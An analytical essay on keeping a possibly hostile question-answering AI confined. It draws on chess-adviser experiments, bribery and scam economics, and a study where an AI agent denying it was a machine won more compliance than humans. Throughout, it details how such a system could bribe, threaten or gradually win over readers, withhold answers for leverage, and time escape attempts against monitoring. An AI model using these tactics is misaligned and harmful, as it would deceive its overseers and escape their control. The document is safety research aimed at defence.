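In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed studying possibly hostile advice in chess, where machines are already far better than people. A player gets advice from a chess program much stronger than she is. A random draw decides whether the program gives advice meant to make her win or lose, and she knows the odds but not the outcome. The odds are bad enough that she would do better to ignore all the advice than to follow all of it. The experiment would test whether she can do better still by choosing which advice to take.

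Programs would play all the parts at first, so that both kinds of adviser could train on millions of practice games, and people could take the player's place later. To see whether the player is listening, the experimenters could have her choose a move before she sees the advice, then let her keep it or switch to a suggested one. They would also look for how low an adviser's chance of being friendly must be before she should ignore it. Miller and colleagues would consider a threshold of 40% worse news for confinement than one of 20%.

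An obviously bad move would give the hostile adviser away, so it has to steer the game towards positions where a bad move looks good to a human, which requires understanding how people misread a chessboard. It could recommend strong moves to win the player's trust, but she might then reach such a good position that she could win without help. The friendly adviser has problems too, because the best move sometimes looks bizarre to people and a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can.

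Chess probably exaggerates how much a hostile adviser must give up to build trust. Each good move it suggests brings it closer to the defeat it is trying to avoid, whereas a system trying to get released may lose nothing by correctly answering a question about metal fatigue. A player who learned to resist hostile chess programs would therefore have beaten an opponent with less freedom to be honest than such a system may have.

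Miller and colleagues also identify cases where a player should follow an adviser that is probably hostile. If a prize is behind one of ten doors, a guess wins 10% of the time, so advice from someone with a 15% chance of being friendly is worth taking. They want to exclude these cases from the experiment because such cases reveal little about how to judge advice. Readers might face something similar in a crisis. If every known treatment for a spreading disease had failed, trying the system's suggestion could look reasonable even to people who distrusted it. This reasoning fails if a hostile answer could make matters worse, which is usually possible outside the game.

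A few amateurs have tried a version with human advisers. *Deception Chess*, a 2023 post by the forum user Zane, describes a game in which a fairly weak player called Alex faced a computer. Three stronger players advised him, and two of them wanted him to lose. Alex won, but at the end he gave one of the deceivers a 70% chance of being the honest adviser.

That deceiver had planned to build Alex's trust by being almost entirely honest and then betray him, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he had a good opportunity. He once invented a threat to Alex's queen to scare him away from what seemed the best move, but later analysis showed that the threat was real. The honest adviser fared worse. He recommended a sacrifice that he believed would win, and everyone else found it suspicious.

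This is very weak evidence about a superhuman adviser. The game lasted about two and a half hours, the advisers were not much better than Alex, and the organiser never got beyond two games. But it does separate judging advisers from judging their moves, which are easy to confuse. Alex judged the advisers badly but judged the moves well enough to win. He said he concentrated on whether each move was good, avoided positions that looked risky, and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign.

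### Which answers readers can check

Readers could take the same approach and judge each answer on its merits. If they could check everything, they would not need to know whether the system was hostile. How much they can check depends on what they ask.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third, although finding them may have been very hard. Similarly, a program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, starting from the axioms. Sarma and Hay explain that such proofs are harder for people to write than even the most rigorous ordinary mathematics, and are mostly used for critical software and for hardware in which mistakes are expensive. A capable answering system could write them itself. Readers would still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because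 a valid proof might prove the wrong claim.

Checking a forecast takes little effort but a long wait, and the forecast may have helped cause the outcome it predicted. A design for a bridge or a vaccine takes much more effort to check. Engineers and doctors can test it for months, but they learn only how it behaves under the conditions they thought to try. They could easily miss a flaw that appears after ten years, or only when two unusual things happen together. Sarma and Hay warn that such hard-to-verify answers could let a system carry out intricate plans without the user's knowledge.

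Advice on matters of judgment may have no independent test. If the system recommends relaxing a safety rule and no accident follows, the advice may have been good or the operators may have been lucky. Most of a system's record will probably come from questions that are easy to check, but readers need trust most when they can't easily check the answer.

### Why checking declines

Readers are likely to check less as the record improves, and they have a sensible reason to. After *n* checked answers without an error, the chance that the next one is wrong is 1/(*n* + 2), according to a simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose a check takes 2 hours and a missed error wastes 200 hours. Checking then saves time on average only while the chance of an error is above 1%, so a reader who follows the rule stops checking after 98 correct answers.

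If the system makes only honest mistakes, a reader may be right to stop checking its answers, because checking does not affect how often it makes them. A hostile system, however, has more reason to lie when readers check less. If readers catch 90% of lies and their trust is worth 100 to the system, it has no reason to lie for a gain below 90. If a record of correct answers then persuades them to check so little that they catch only 5%, any gain above 5 makes lying worthwhile.

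Experiments with AI advice are only a partial guide to how people would behave. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people followed Claude's advice less often after they had recognized a wrong answer, though they still followed it in most later cases. But Claude argued for wrong answers too often to build up a long record of correct ones, so the experiment does not show whether people would notice the first error after a year of accurate answers.

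Operators can prevent some of the decline by fixing the rate of checking in advance. They could check a random 10% of answers however good the record was, choosing them after the system had answered so that it could not know which ones they would check. If the checks exposed 80% of the lies among those answers, the overall chance of discovery would be 8%, and a system that valued trust at 100 would have no reason to lie for a gain below 8. This would protect routine work fairly well. It would not deter a lie worth 150, because the system would gain more than the 100 it stood to lose even if discovery were certain. For a decision of that size, somebody has to check the answer before anyone acts on it.

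Operators could also plant test questions. Backus and Little (2018) studied experts who bluff to protect their reputations, and found that they may admit uncertainty if they fear being caught answering a question that has no answer. Operators could similarly ask questions that look impossible to check, and on which a hostile system would gain by lying, when they secretly know the answers. If the system could not distinguish these from real questions, it would risk discovery whenever it lied. A very capable system might well recognise the planted questions, and convincing ones would be hard to find because operators seldom know the answers to the kind of question they most need help with. They might get a few from other laboratories' unpublished results, as long as those had never appeared in the system's training data.

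## Real rewards compared with false promises

Many frauds fail if the victim checks whether the prize exists. The victim of a fake investment, for example, may discover the fraud when he tries to withdraw his money. An offer from a superhuman answering system might pass this kind of check. If the system offered a reader a cure, a proof or a profitable forecast, the cure might work, the proof might be valid and the forecast might come true.

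An offer like this is closer to bribery than to fraud. A fraudster deceives his victim into giving him something, and she bears most of the loss. A briber gives an employee something valuable for misusing a power that belongs to her employer. The employee usually knows what she is doing and gets what she was promised, while the loss falls on her employer, its customers or the public. Most defences against fraud work by correcting a false belief, so they do little to stop bribery.

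The system could persuade someone without lying. It could tell a biologist that it can design a drug for her brother's disease, that it needs a network connection to finish the work, and that there is a 50% chance the connection will cause serious harm, nearly all of it to strangers. If all of this were true, training the system to be perfectly honest would not prevent the offer. The role-plays in which a person playing a confined AI tries to persuade a guard to release it do not show how people would respond to such an offer, because Yudkowsky's rules barred the AI player from offering the guard anything of real value.

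### What the reader stands to gain

Suppose that connecting the system gives the reader a 90% chance of a benefit worth 100 to her. There is also a 50% chance that it causes harm totalling 10,000, of which she would bear 10. Her expected gain is:

0.9 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 85

For everyone together, including her, the result is:

0.9 × 100 − 0.5 × 10,000 = −4,910

A reader who cares only about herself would accept without being wrong about any fact. She would still gain 80 if the harm were certain, so a better warning would not change her mind. The problem is her incentives, because she gets the whole benefit and bears a thousandth of the harm. She would refuse only if her share of the harm were more than 180, or 1.8% of the total.

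Operators can pay readers to report such offers. Any reward above 85 would make reporting better for her than accepting, and a reward just above that would be small compared with an expected harm of 5,000. But the system could respond by offering more, and her brother's life may matter more to her than any sum of money.

Most people also care at least a little about strangers. In this example, a reader who weighted other people's losses at just 2% of her own would refuse if she believed the figures. To win her over, the system would have to make the harm seem smaller or offer something that benefits other people too.

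In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong argues that genuine altruism is no defence, because the system can offer a world free of hunger, war or disease and find arguments that freeing it is "the moral and profitable thing to do". If a cure were worth 20,000 to humanity, a 90% chance of getting it would outweigh the expected harm by 13,000. An altruist would accept, with good reason if the figures were right. But she may have only the system's word for them, so she could still be deceived in the ordinary way.

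Several altruistic readers would probably disagree about the risk. If any one of eight readers can connect the system, the reader who thinks harm is least likely will decide for all of them. Requiring several approvals prevents this.

### Promises, payments and threats

A reader also has to consider whether the system will keep its promises. If it promises her the cure after its release, she has to help it first, and afterwards it no longer needs her. Its reputation gives it a reason to keep promises while it is confined, but much less reason once it is free.

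The economist Thomas Schelling discussed how to make promises credible in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A promise is credible if the person making it would lose by breaking it. Schelling pointed out that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because it can then borrow money and sign contracts. Nobody can sue an answering system, so it cannot make its promises credible in this way.

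Schelling also described a kidnapper who wants to free his captive but fears the captive will identify him. The captive's promise of silence alone gives the kidnapper little assurance. The promise becomes credible if the captive confesses to something shameful, or does something shameful in front of the kidnapper, because the kidnapper could then ruin him if he talked. For more ordinary exchanges, Schelling suggested dividing a large deal into small steps, so that neither side gains much by cheating on one step and both would lose the later steps if either cheated.

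A selfish reader could accept a promise even if she thought it was probably false. In the example, her expected share of the harm is only 5, so she would gain on average by pursuing a benefit worth 100 if she had more than a 5% chance of getting it.

Giving the reader a reward in advance is much more persuasive than promising one, because she does not have to trust the system. She can test a forecast or have an expert check a proof before she does anything in return. But she can also keep the reward and refuse the system's request, since the system cannot take back a proof she has read.

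The system could reduce this problem by giving the reward in parts. It might give her one profitable share forecast a week and ask for a slightly larger favour each time. Every forecast that came true would make the next one more believable. After the first favour, she would also have a secret to hide from her employer, which the system could use to threaten her. If the reward were a mathematical proof, the system could use known cryptographic methods to convince her that it had the proof without revealing it.

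Neither side needs to trust the other if one action produces both the benefit and the harm. Suppose the reader runs a program on outside computers that works out a drug's structure but also gives the system access to those computers. The reader would get the drug design, and the system would escape at the same moment.

Schelling noted that a promise burdens its maker when it works and a threat does so when it fails, because those are the cases in which the maker has to carry it out. A confined system has few ways to carry out a threat. It could refuse to answer, or put a reader's secret into an answer that her colleague will see. It could also threaten to punish her later if somebody else releases it, but it would gain nothing by punishing her then, so this threat is as hard to believe as a promise of a later reward. A bribe gives the reader a reason to keep quiet, whereas a threat gives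 her a reason to ask for help, unless it concerns something she wants to hide.

### Insiders who took money

In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to steal customers' data. The data helped the criminals pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. It did not include passwords or give direct access to anyone's money, according to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025). The breach affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase estimated that it would cost between $180 million and $400 million.

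Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, trace the theft to a service centre in India run by TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing company. Their source said the agents earned $500 to $700 a month. A lawsuit against TaskUs alleges that the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account, roughly a third of a month's wages, and that one employee sometimes took 200 photographs in a day. Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, adds that this employee and an accomplice allegedly recruited colleagues, and that team leaders and managers took part.

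TaskUs rejects the allegations and says it found only two employees who had stolen data. It dismissed 226 people at the centre, and the lawsuit alleges that it did so because it could not identify everyone involved. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India (Bloomberg Law, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025). In July 2026 a judge removed some of the claims against TaskUs (Perera, *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit*, 2026).

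The thieves also threatened to publish what they had stolen unless Coinbase paid them $20 million. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the thieves' arrest and conviction.

The second case involves C&M Software, a company that connects Brazilian financial institutions to the central bank's payment system. In March 2025 a stranger approached one of its junior developers outside a bar in São Paulo and, according to Bitdefender, already knew details of his job. The developer told police that he received 5,000 reais for his login and password, which he gave to the courier who brought the money, and then another 10,000 reais in cash for entering commands on the company's systems (Apura Cyber Intelligence, 2025). The two payments were together worth about $2,700, according to The Record.

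On 30 June the criminals made 166 transfers in five hours and took 541 million reais from the reserve account of one bank, BMP. That was about $100 million, at the exchange rate in Associated Press' *Police in Brazil arrest suspect over $100M banking hack* (2025), and about 36,000 times what they had paid the developer. Police arrested the developer three days later. Investigators froze about half of the stolen money, according to Bitdefender, although estimates of the total loss vary.

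C&M describes the approach to its employee as social engineering, while the police describe it as bribery. By the company's own account, the stranger introduced himself as "linked to hackers" and offered money. If so, the developer had a fair idea of whom he was dealing with. This makes the case relevant to the lower-bound argument in a way that most fraud is not, because the recruiter succeeded without pretending to be respectable. However, he first approached the developer in person, which an answering system cannot do.

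The payments also show how criminals deal with mistrust. The courier exchanged cash for credentials on the spot, so the developer did not have to rely on a promise. Splitting the work into two paid stages gave both sides a reason to continue, much as Schelling suggested.

In both cases the bribes were far smaller than the damage. Even if the criminals had paid $200 for each of the 69,000 Coinbase customers, the bribes would have come to about $14 million, less than a tenth of Coinbase's lowest estimate of its costs. The size of a bribe probably depends on what the employee earns and what she fears losing, because a briber has no reason to pay more than she will accept. Two cases cannot establish this as a rule. They also don't show how often employees accept bribes, since nobody knows how many others refused.

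The criminals chose people in ordinary jobs whose routine access was enough, such as an agent who could open customer accounts. An investigator told Weiss and Roberts that low wages make support agents easier to bribe. Operators should therefore worry as much about the technician who maintains the terminal as about the senior scientists they carefully vet. But the system can make offers only to people who read its answers, so operators can keep the technician away from the answers and give the readers no way to connect anything. A bribe would then have to reach the technician through a reader.

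A reader who has been fooled may learn the truth by consulting a colleague, but one who has accepted a bribe may offer the colleague a share, as the alleged recruitment at TaskUs suggests. Unlike cash, a cure can be shared by two families without either getting less. If a connection needed two approvals and both approvers wanted the cure, each could still gain 85. The second approver should therefore be someone with nothing to gain from the answer.

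Higher pay would make $200 for a photograph less tempting, but it would not protect a reader whose brother is dying. Operators have one advantage over TaskUs and C&M. The recruiter approached the developer outside a bar, where his employer could not see them, but an answering system has to make its offer in writing on the operators' equipment. If people who never deal with the system read the transcripts, and readers can't delete them, those people are likely to notice a plain offer, though they might miss one that looks like a technical requirement.

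### Asking for the prize

The operators have a further defence, because their institution can ask the answering system for a cure. If the system answers, readers get the benefit without releasing the system. This defence would not work against a cash bribe, since C&M could not have obtained the criminals' money by asking for it.

The more freely the system answers ordinary questions, the less it can offer the reader in exchange for releasing it. Suppose an ordinary question gives her an 85% chance of the same benefit. Releasing the system raises that to 90%, which is worth only 5 to her, and her expected share of the harm is also 5. If the question already gives her the full 90%, releasing the system gains her nothing and still exposes her to the expected harm of 5.

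Some rewards are still hard to claim in this way. An institution may ask about common cancers but never about the rare disease that a reader's brother has. If operators forbid readers from asking personal questions so that the system learns less about them, that leaves the system with answers it can offer them. Operators could instead let a colleague submit a reworded version of the reader's question. A profitable share forecast is harder to handle because it loses its value if too many people act on it, and an employer would have good reasons not to let staff trade on the system's answers.

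The system can keep its bargaining power by withholding answers. It might give the institution a vague reply about a disease, then offer one reader the full treatment in exchange for access. The operators would notice only if they knew the system could have done better. With a superhuman system they usually wouldn't know, because they would be left without a cure whether it had failed to find one or was hiding it. Checking a random sample of its answers would not help much, since that measures how accurate the answers are and not how much they leave out.

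The system can't offer a cure in exchange for its release without telling somebody that it has one. If the operators see the offer, they learn that the system has been withholding answers and wants to be released. The scheme depends on the reader keeping the offer secret, so a reward for reporting offers could be worth far more than it costs.

A more careful system could falsely tell everyone that it needs a network connection to find the cure, and an honest system might truthfully say the same. The operators might be unable to tell the two apart, but at least they, rather than a single reader, would decide whether to provide the connection. They should count the full possible harm of 10,000. A company that would profit from the cure and expected the public to bear most of the harm would have the same bad incentives as the reader, on a larger scale.

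Operators could also put the same question to several different systems that cannot communicate. Armstrong suggests this because the systems are unlikely to invent the same lie. It is a weaker check on withholding, since they can all answer "I don't know" without coordinating. However, a full answer from one system would end the others' bargaining power. If each of four systems independently withheld the answer half the time, all four would do so only about 6% of the time. Systems with similar training would probably make similar choices, which would raise that figure.

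Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only for answers nobody reads. If reward were its only goal, it would have no reason to withhold information. It has no information beforehand about whether people will read an answer, so a vague answer could reduce its reward. The design suits mathematical proofs, which a program can check without showing them to anyone, much better than cures, which need tests on patients.

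## Cost per target, choice of victims and fear of punishment

A genuine cure might tempt a careful reader who would never fall for a fake one. A fraudster seldom has to tempt anyone so careful, because he can look for an easier target. He works for money, so each target has to be worth his time. An answering system cannot choose its readers, because its operators do that, but it has little reason to limit the time it spends on each one. It also cannot be imprisoned, though few fraudsters are imprisoned either.

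### Why a scammer wants most people to ignore him

Email scammers often claim to need help moving a fortune out of Nigeria, even though the story is notorious. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) reports that 51% of the scam emails on a website that collects them named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named other West African countries. Herley argues that the implausible story saves the scammer money.

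Sending the email costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies takes up the scammer's time, and those who back out before paying have wasted it. Herley calls a target *viable* if pursuing her brings a profit. Let *d* be the share of people who are viable, *G* the gain from a viable target, and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who is not. The average profit per person from pursuing everyone is:

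*d* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *C*

Suppose that one person in 1,000 is viable and that the gain from each viable person is $2,000. If each pursuit costs $20, the scammer loses an average of about $18 per pursuit. If it costs $0.20, he earns about $1.80. He breaks even when the viable share of people, *d*, equals *C*/(*G* + *C*), where *C* is the cost of a pursuit and *G* is the gain. That share is about one person in 100 at the higher cost and one in 10,000 at the lower.

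A scammer who cannot cut his cost per target can still pursue fewer people. Suppose an absurd story puts off half of the viable targets but 999 in 1,000 of the others. For each person he emails, he now gains an average of $1 from viable targets and spends 2 cents on the rest, so he makes a profit where he previously made a loss.

Fraudsters therefore leave alone many people who would have paid. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the attacker can judge fairly well who is viable. His best strategy is to pursue about 82% of viable people if they make up a tenth of the population, but only 34% if they make up a hundredth. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24.

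This should make operators cautious about a reader who has never lost money to fraud, since she may be hard to deceive or may never have been worth a fraudster's effort. Education is not a reliable sign of resistance either. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a security blogger's response to the paper, cites a linguistic analysis of these emails whose author said that the victims were mainly well-educated people such as professors, doctors and bankers. The blog is weak evidence, but it fits the model, in which victims need only respond to this particular story and have money to send.

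### Inside a romance-baiting company

A *romance-baiting scam* builds an emotional bond over weeks of messages before pushing a fake investment. By the same arithmetic, it looks unprofitable, because each target takes weeks of work. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) investigated how the companies behind these scams operate. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, mostly from compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of whom had survived human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

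Workers begin by messaging huge numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number. They chat with the promising ones for weeks or months, then pass those who trust them to a senior specialist, who steers these victims to a fake cryptocurrency platform. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% made contact and built trust. The other 13% ran the fake investments, laundered the money, maintained the technology and managed the other staff. Other companies may divide the work differently.

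The companies can afford so much conversation partly because they force people to do the work for little or no pay. They also drop unpromising targets early. One trafficked worker described having to learn each target's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, after which the team decided whether to continue. Workers gave up on people who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts.

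A victim's caution does not always deter a scammer. One victim refused to invest for a long time and told the scammer that it looked risky. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort, and suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's account instead. The victim described falling into the trap gradually. The scammer presumably judged that this victim was worth the extra weeks of effort.

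AI already does some of the writing. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, adjust their tone and draft replies. None reported a company that had fully automated trust-building. Insiders explained that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, adds that some companies also collect ransoms for their workers, including $40,000 from one family.

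### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could build the trust by itself. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text each of two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One partner was human and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers did not know that it was a machine. The agent made typing mistakes, paused before replying and sometimes started conversations. It also had instructions to deny being an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

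The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, compared with 18% for the human partners. Volunteers also gave the AI a higher average trust score (3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.31) and sent it most of their messages. One volunteer called its companionship "almost addictive".

The gap in compliance is less certain than it looks, because 22 of the 32 people who enrolled finished, and the percentages amount to about ten people against four. Gressel and colleagues call the gap significant but report no statistical test of it, although they report one for trust.

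The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle game and the AI asked for help trying out an app that it claimed to have written, according to Greenberg. The researchers varied the requests so that volunteers would not notice the same one twice, but people may be more willing to help a friend with his own project than to play a game he likes. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not practised scammers. The experiments with debaters and canvassers offer a better comparison with skilled persuaders.

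The AI also had a false identity. When a few volunteers suspected that it was a machine, its excuses reassured nearly all of them. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it, perhaps because the clues were obvious in hindsight. Readers of an answering system know from the first day that it is a machine, so the experiment does not show that they would come to trust it as a friend.

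It does suggest that the most labour-intensive part of this fraud could become very cheap. If the cost of pursuing a target fell from $20 to $0.20, as in the earlier example, a company could profitably keep pursuing many people it now drops. Fraud statistics from a period of cheap AI would cover more cautious targets, and would be better evidence about the kind of person who might read an answering system's output.

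### Readers whom somebody else chose

Existing scam statistics are hard to apply to a few vetted readers. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) found that nearly half of consumers reported at least one scam attempt a week. The alliance's 2026 survey covered 58,900 adults in 42 markets. In the previous year, 75% of them had encountered a scam, 35% had interacted with a scammer and 9% had lost money.

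These figures produce very different success rates. If everyone who lost money had interacted with a scammer, about one in four of those who interacted lost something, but these were people who chose to respond and whom scammers often chose to keep pursuing. The rate per attempt must be far lower, because many people face dozens of attempts a year, including messages they delete unread. Neither rate measures the chance that a trained reader would yield to a system that had months to try to persuade her.

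Operators should benefit from choosing who reads the system's answers. Fraudsters look for lonely, trusting and responsive people with money, while operators can hire people who keep expressing doubts. If one person in 1,000 would fall for a mass email and the operators pick eight readers without vetting, the chance that at least one of them would fall for it is about 0.8%. Good vetting would lower that chance.

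But this calculation treats a target's viability as fixed, when it probably depends on how much effort the attacker makes. Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* divides attacks into those whose cost rises little with the number of targets, such as mass emails, and those that need work on each target. It argues that most people escape the second kind because nobody targets them. If the attacker's costs were zero or his possible gain infinite, this protection would vanish, and each defender would again face an opponent who keeps trying every available method.

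Readers of a hostile answering system would be close to that position. The operators pay for the computing, and the readers come back every day of their own accord. The system could give each reader the attention that a scam company saves for its best prospects. If months of individual effort won over one person in 20 instead of one in 1,000, there would be about a 34% chance that at least one of eight unvetted readers gave in.

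Nobody knows how much extra effort would raise the success rate, because once fraudsters drop a target, there is no way to see whether persistence would have worked. Someone dropped after three sceptical replies might never have given in, or might have given in six weeks later. This gap weakens both the lower-bound argument, because the successes come from people whom fraudsters selected, and the optimists' case, because many of the failures come from people on whom fraudsters spent almost no effort.

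Herley points out that a scammer needs many victims before he can learn to recognise good targets. When viable targets are rare, he may run out of money first. If each pursuit costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, a scammer with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all before he finds a single victim. A system with only eight readers could not learn by trial and error, because a few failed attempts might expose it. It would have to rely on its general knowledge of people and on what the readers' questions revealed.

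### The chance of arrest

A simple measure of how strongly the law deters a crime is the probability of punishment multiplied by the penalty. Gressel and colleagues state that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting scams. If a conviction meant five years in prison, a 0.05% chance of conviction would give an expected sentence of less than one day. In his 2012 model, Herley treats the risk of arrest as negligible and assumes that cost is the main limit on attackers. On these assumptions, not fearing punishment gives a system almost no advantage over a human fraudster.

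The 0.05% figure is doubtful, however. Gressel and colleagues cite a 2024 news release from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance for it, but the release's text does not contain it. In *To Catch a Hacker*, Eoyang, Peters and colleagues reached the same figure by comparing arrests with crime reports. They estimated that US authorities made between 871 and 927 arrests for computer crime in 2016, about 0.3% of the 298,728 reports that the FBI's complaint centre received that year. They then assumed that only one victim in six reports the crime, which lowers the rate to about 0.05%.

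This is the rate of arrests per incident, and a professional fraudster commits many. With an independent 0.05% chance of arrest each time, someone who committed 1,000 would have a 39% chance of being caught at least once. The estimate may also be too low for fraud, because most of the arrests that Eoyang and colleagues counted were for hacking, while the complaints included many frauds. The National Academies warn that US crime statistics cover cybercrime poorly, and Lawfare reports that the think tank behind the estimate found no data on the worldwide rate. Freedom from legal risk could therefore be worth more to a career criminal than one would expect from the 0.05% figure, though perhaps not much more if the local authorities protect him.

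Many of the people who write romance-baiting messages commit fraud partly because they fear punishment from their managers, who threaten them with violence if they miss their quotas and trap them in debt. Gressel and colleagues note that their human partners lacked this desperate motivation, so real scammers might have done better than 18%. An answering system with no fear of the law would also lack this fear of managers.

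Fear of punishment can still deter the system's readers. The woman who moved her savings broke no law, so the caller did not have to overcome a fear of prosecution. But a reader who knowingly connects the system to a network could lose her job and perhaps go to prison. Police arrested the developer at C&M Software, for example. The system would have to persuade her despite that risk, or hide what the action would do. Operators can strengthen this protection by making sure readers know the penalties and know that somebody would trace the connection to them.

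### What operators can use instead of a court

A fraudster also loses something when a target sees through him, but usually not much. The next target won't have heard of the name he used. An identity for a fake social media or dating profile costs $70 to $100, according to Gressel and colleagues, and one insider said a copy of an investment website cost a little over $200. Larger losses are often temporary. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* reports that when police take down criminals' online infrastructure, the criminals replace it within weeks.

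An answering system cannot change its name to escape its record, as a human fraudster can. If one reader reports an attempt at manipulation, the operators can warn other readers, search the transcripts for similar attempts, and shut the system down or retrain it. They can do the same for every copy, because copies with the same training are likely to behave alike, whereas arresting one fraudster reveals much less about how another will behave.

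For a system whose effort is almost free, the consequences of failure take the place of Herley's cost. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *q* the chance that the operators act on a failed one, and *L* what the system would lose if they did. With *G* as its gain from success, a hostile system benefits from trying only if:

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *L*

Suppose the system would lose as much from being shut down as it would gain from release. If the operators shut it down after half of all failed attempts, it should try only when its chance of success is above one in three. If they shut it down after one failure in a hundred, a 1% chance is enough.

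The operators will act on a failed attempt only if they notice it, recognise it as deliberate, and are willing to give up the system. If they do the first 80% of the time and each of the others half of the time, *q* is only 20%, and the system should try whenever its chance of success is above 17%. A company that has spent a lot of money on a system has a strong motive to believe that a suspicious answer was an honest mistake. It could commit in advance to a response, and give the decision to people who do not profit from the system.

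Automatic filters may catch few scams that begin by building trust. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial moderation tools on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations that stopped before any request for money, and none of the tools correctly identified any of them. One of the tools, Llama Guard 3, caught 98% of simulated tax scams, whose messages contain threats and demands. The romance-baiting messages are friendly, and each is harmless by itself.

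Anthropic told Greenberg that its newer model, Claude Opus 5, responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations, but the researchers think this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request for money. They recommend looking for patterns across a long conversation, such as rapidly growing intimacy followed by talk of money. Operators could likewise look for growing intimacy followed by talk of access.

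Operators could also make targets harder to choose. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* proposes fake bank accounts that waste criminals' effort, and operators could employ decoy readers who pretend to resent the safety rules. In the earlier example, a system that was 88% sure a reader was susceptible had a 44% chance of success with her. If half of the readers who gave this impression were decoys, the chance would fall to 22%, which is below the one-in-three threshold, so the system would do better not to try. The decoys would not disadvantage an honest system, though a very capable system might recognise them.

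All of this assumes that the system cares what happens to it or to its plans. If it does not, *L* is zero and the threat has no effect. A predictor with no stake in the outcome would not need deterring, because *G* would be zero too. But the threat would not stop a system that has merely learned to flatter its readers, because such a system does not weigh the risk of being caught. Shutting it down would still stop the flattery, whatever it wants. Retraining might also work, but if the operators train only against the attempts they catch, they could produce a system whose attempts are harder to catch.

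Resetting the system after each question could weaken deterrence, just as announcing its replacement could, because a system that cares only about the current conversation has almost nothing to lose. A system that wants its later copies to succeed has much more at stake, so operators would need to know what the system values to tell which penalty would deter it.

Even where deterrence works, it stops only the attempts that are less likely to succeed. Raising *q* from 1% to 50% would stop a hostile system from making attempts with a 1% to 33% chance of success. The system would still make attempts with a better chance, and it would have a stronger reason to wait for them.
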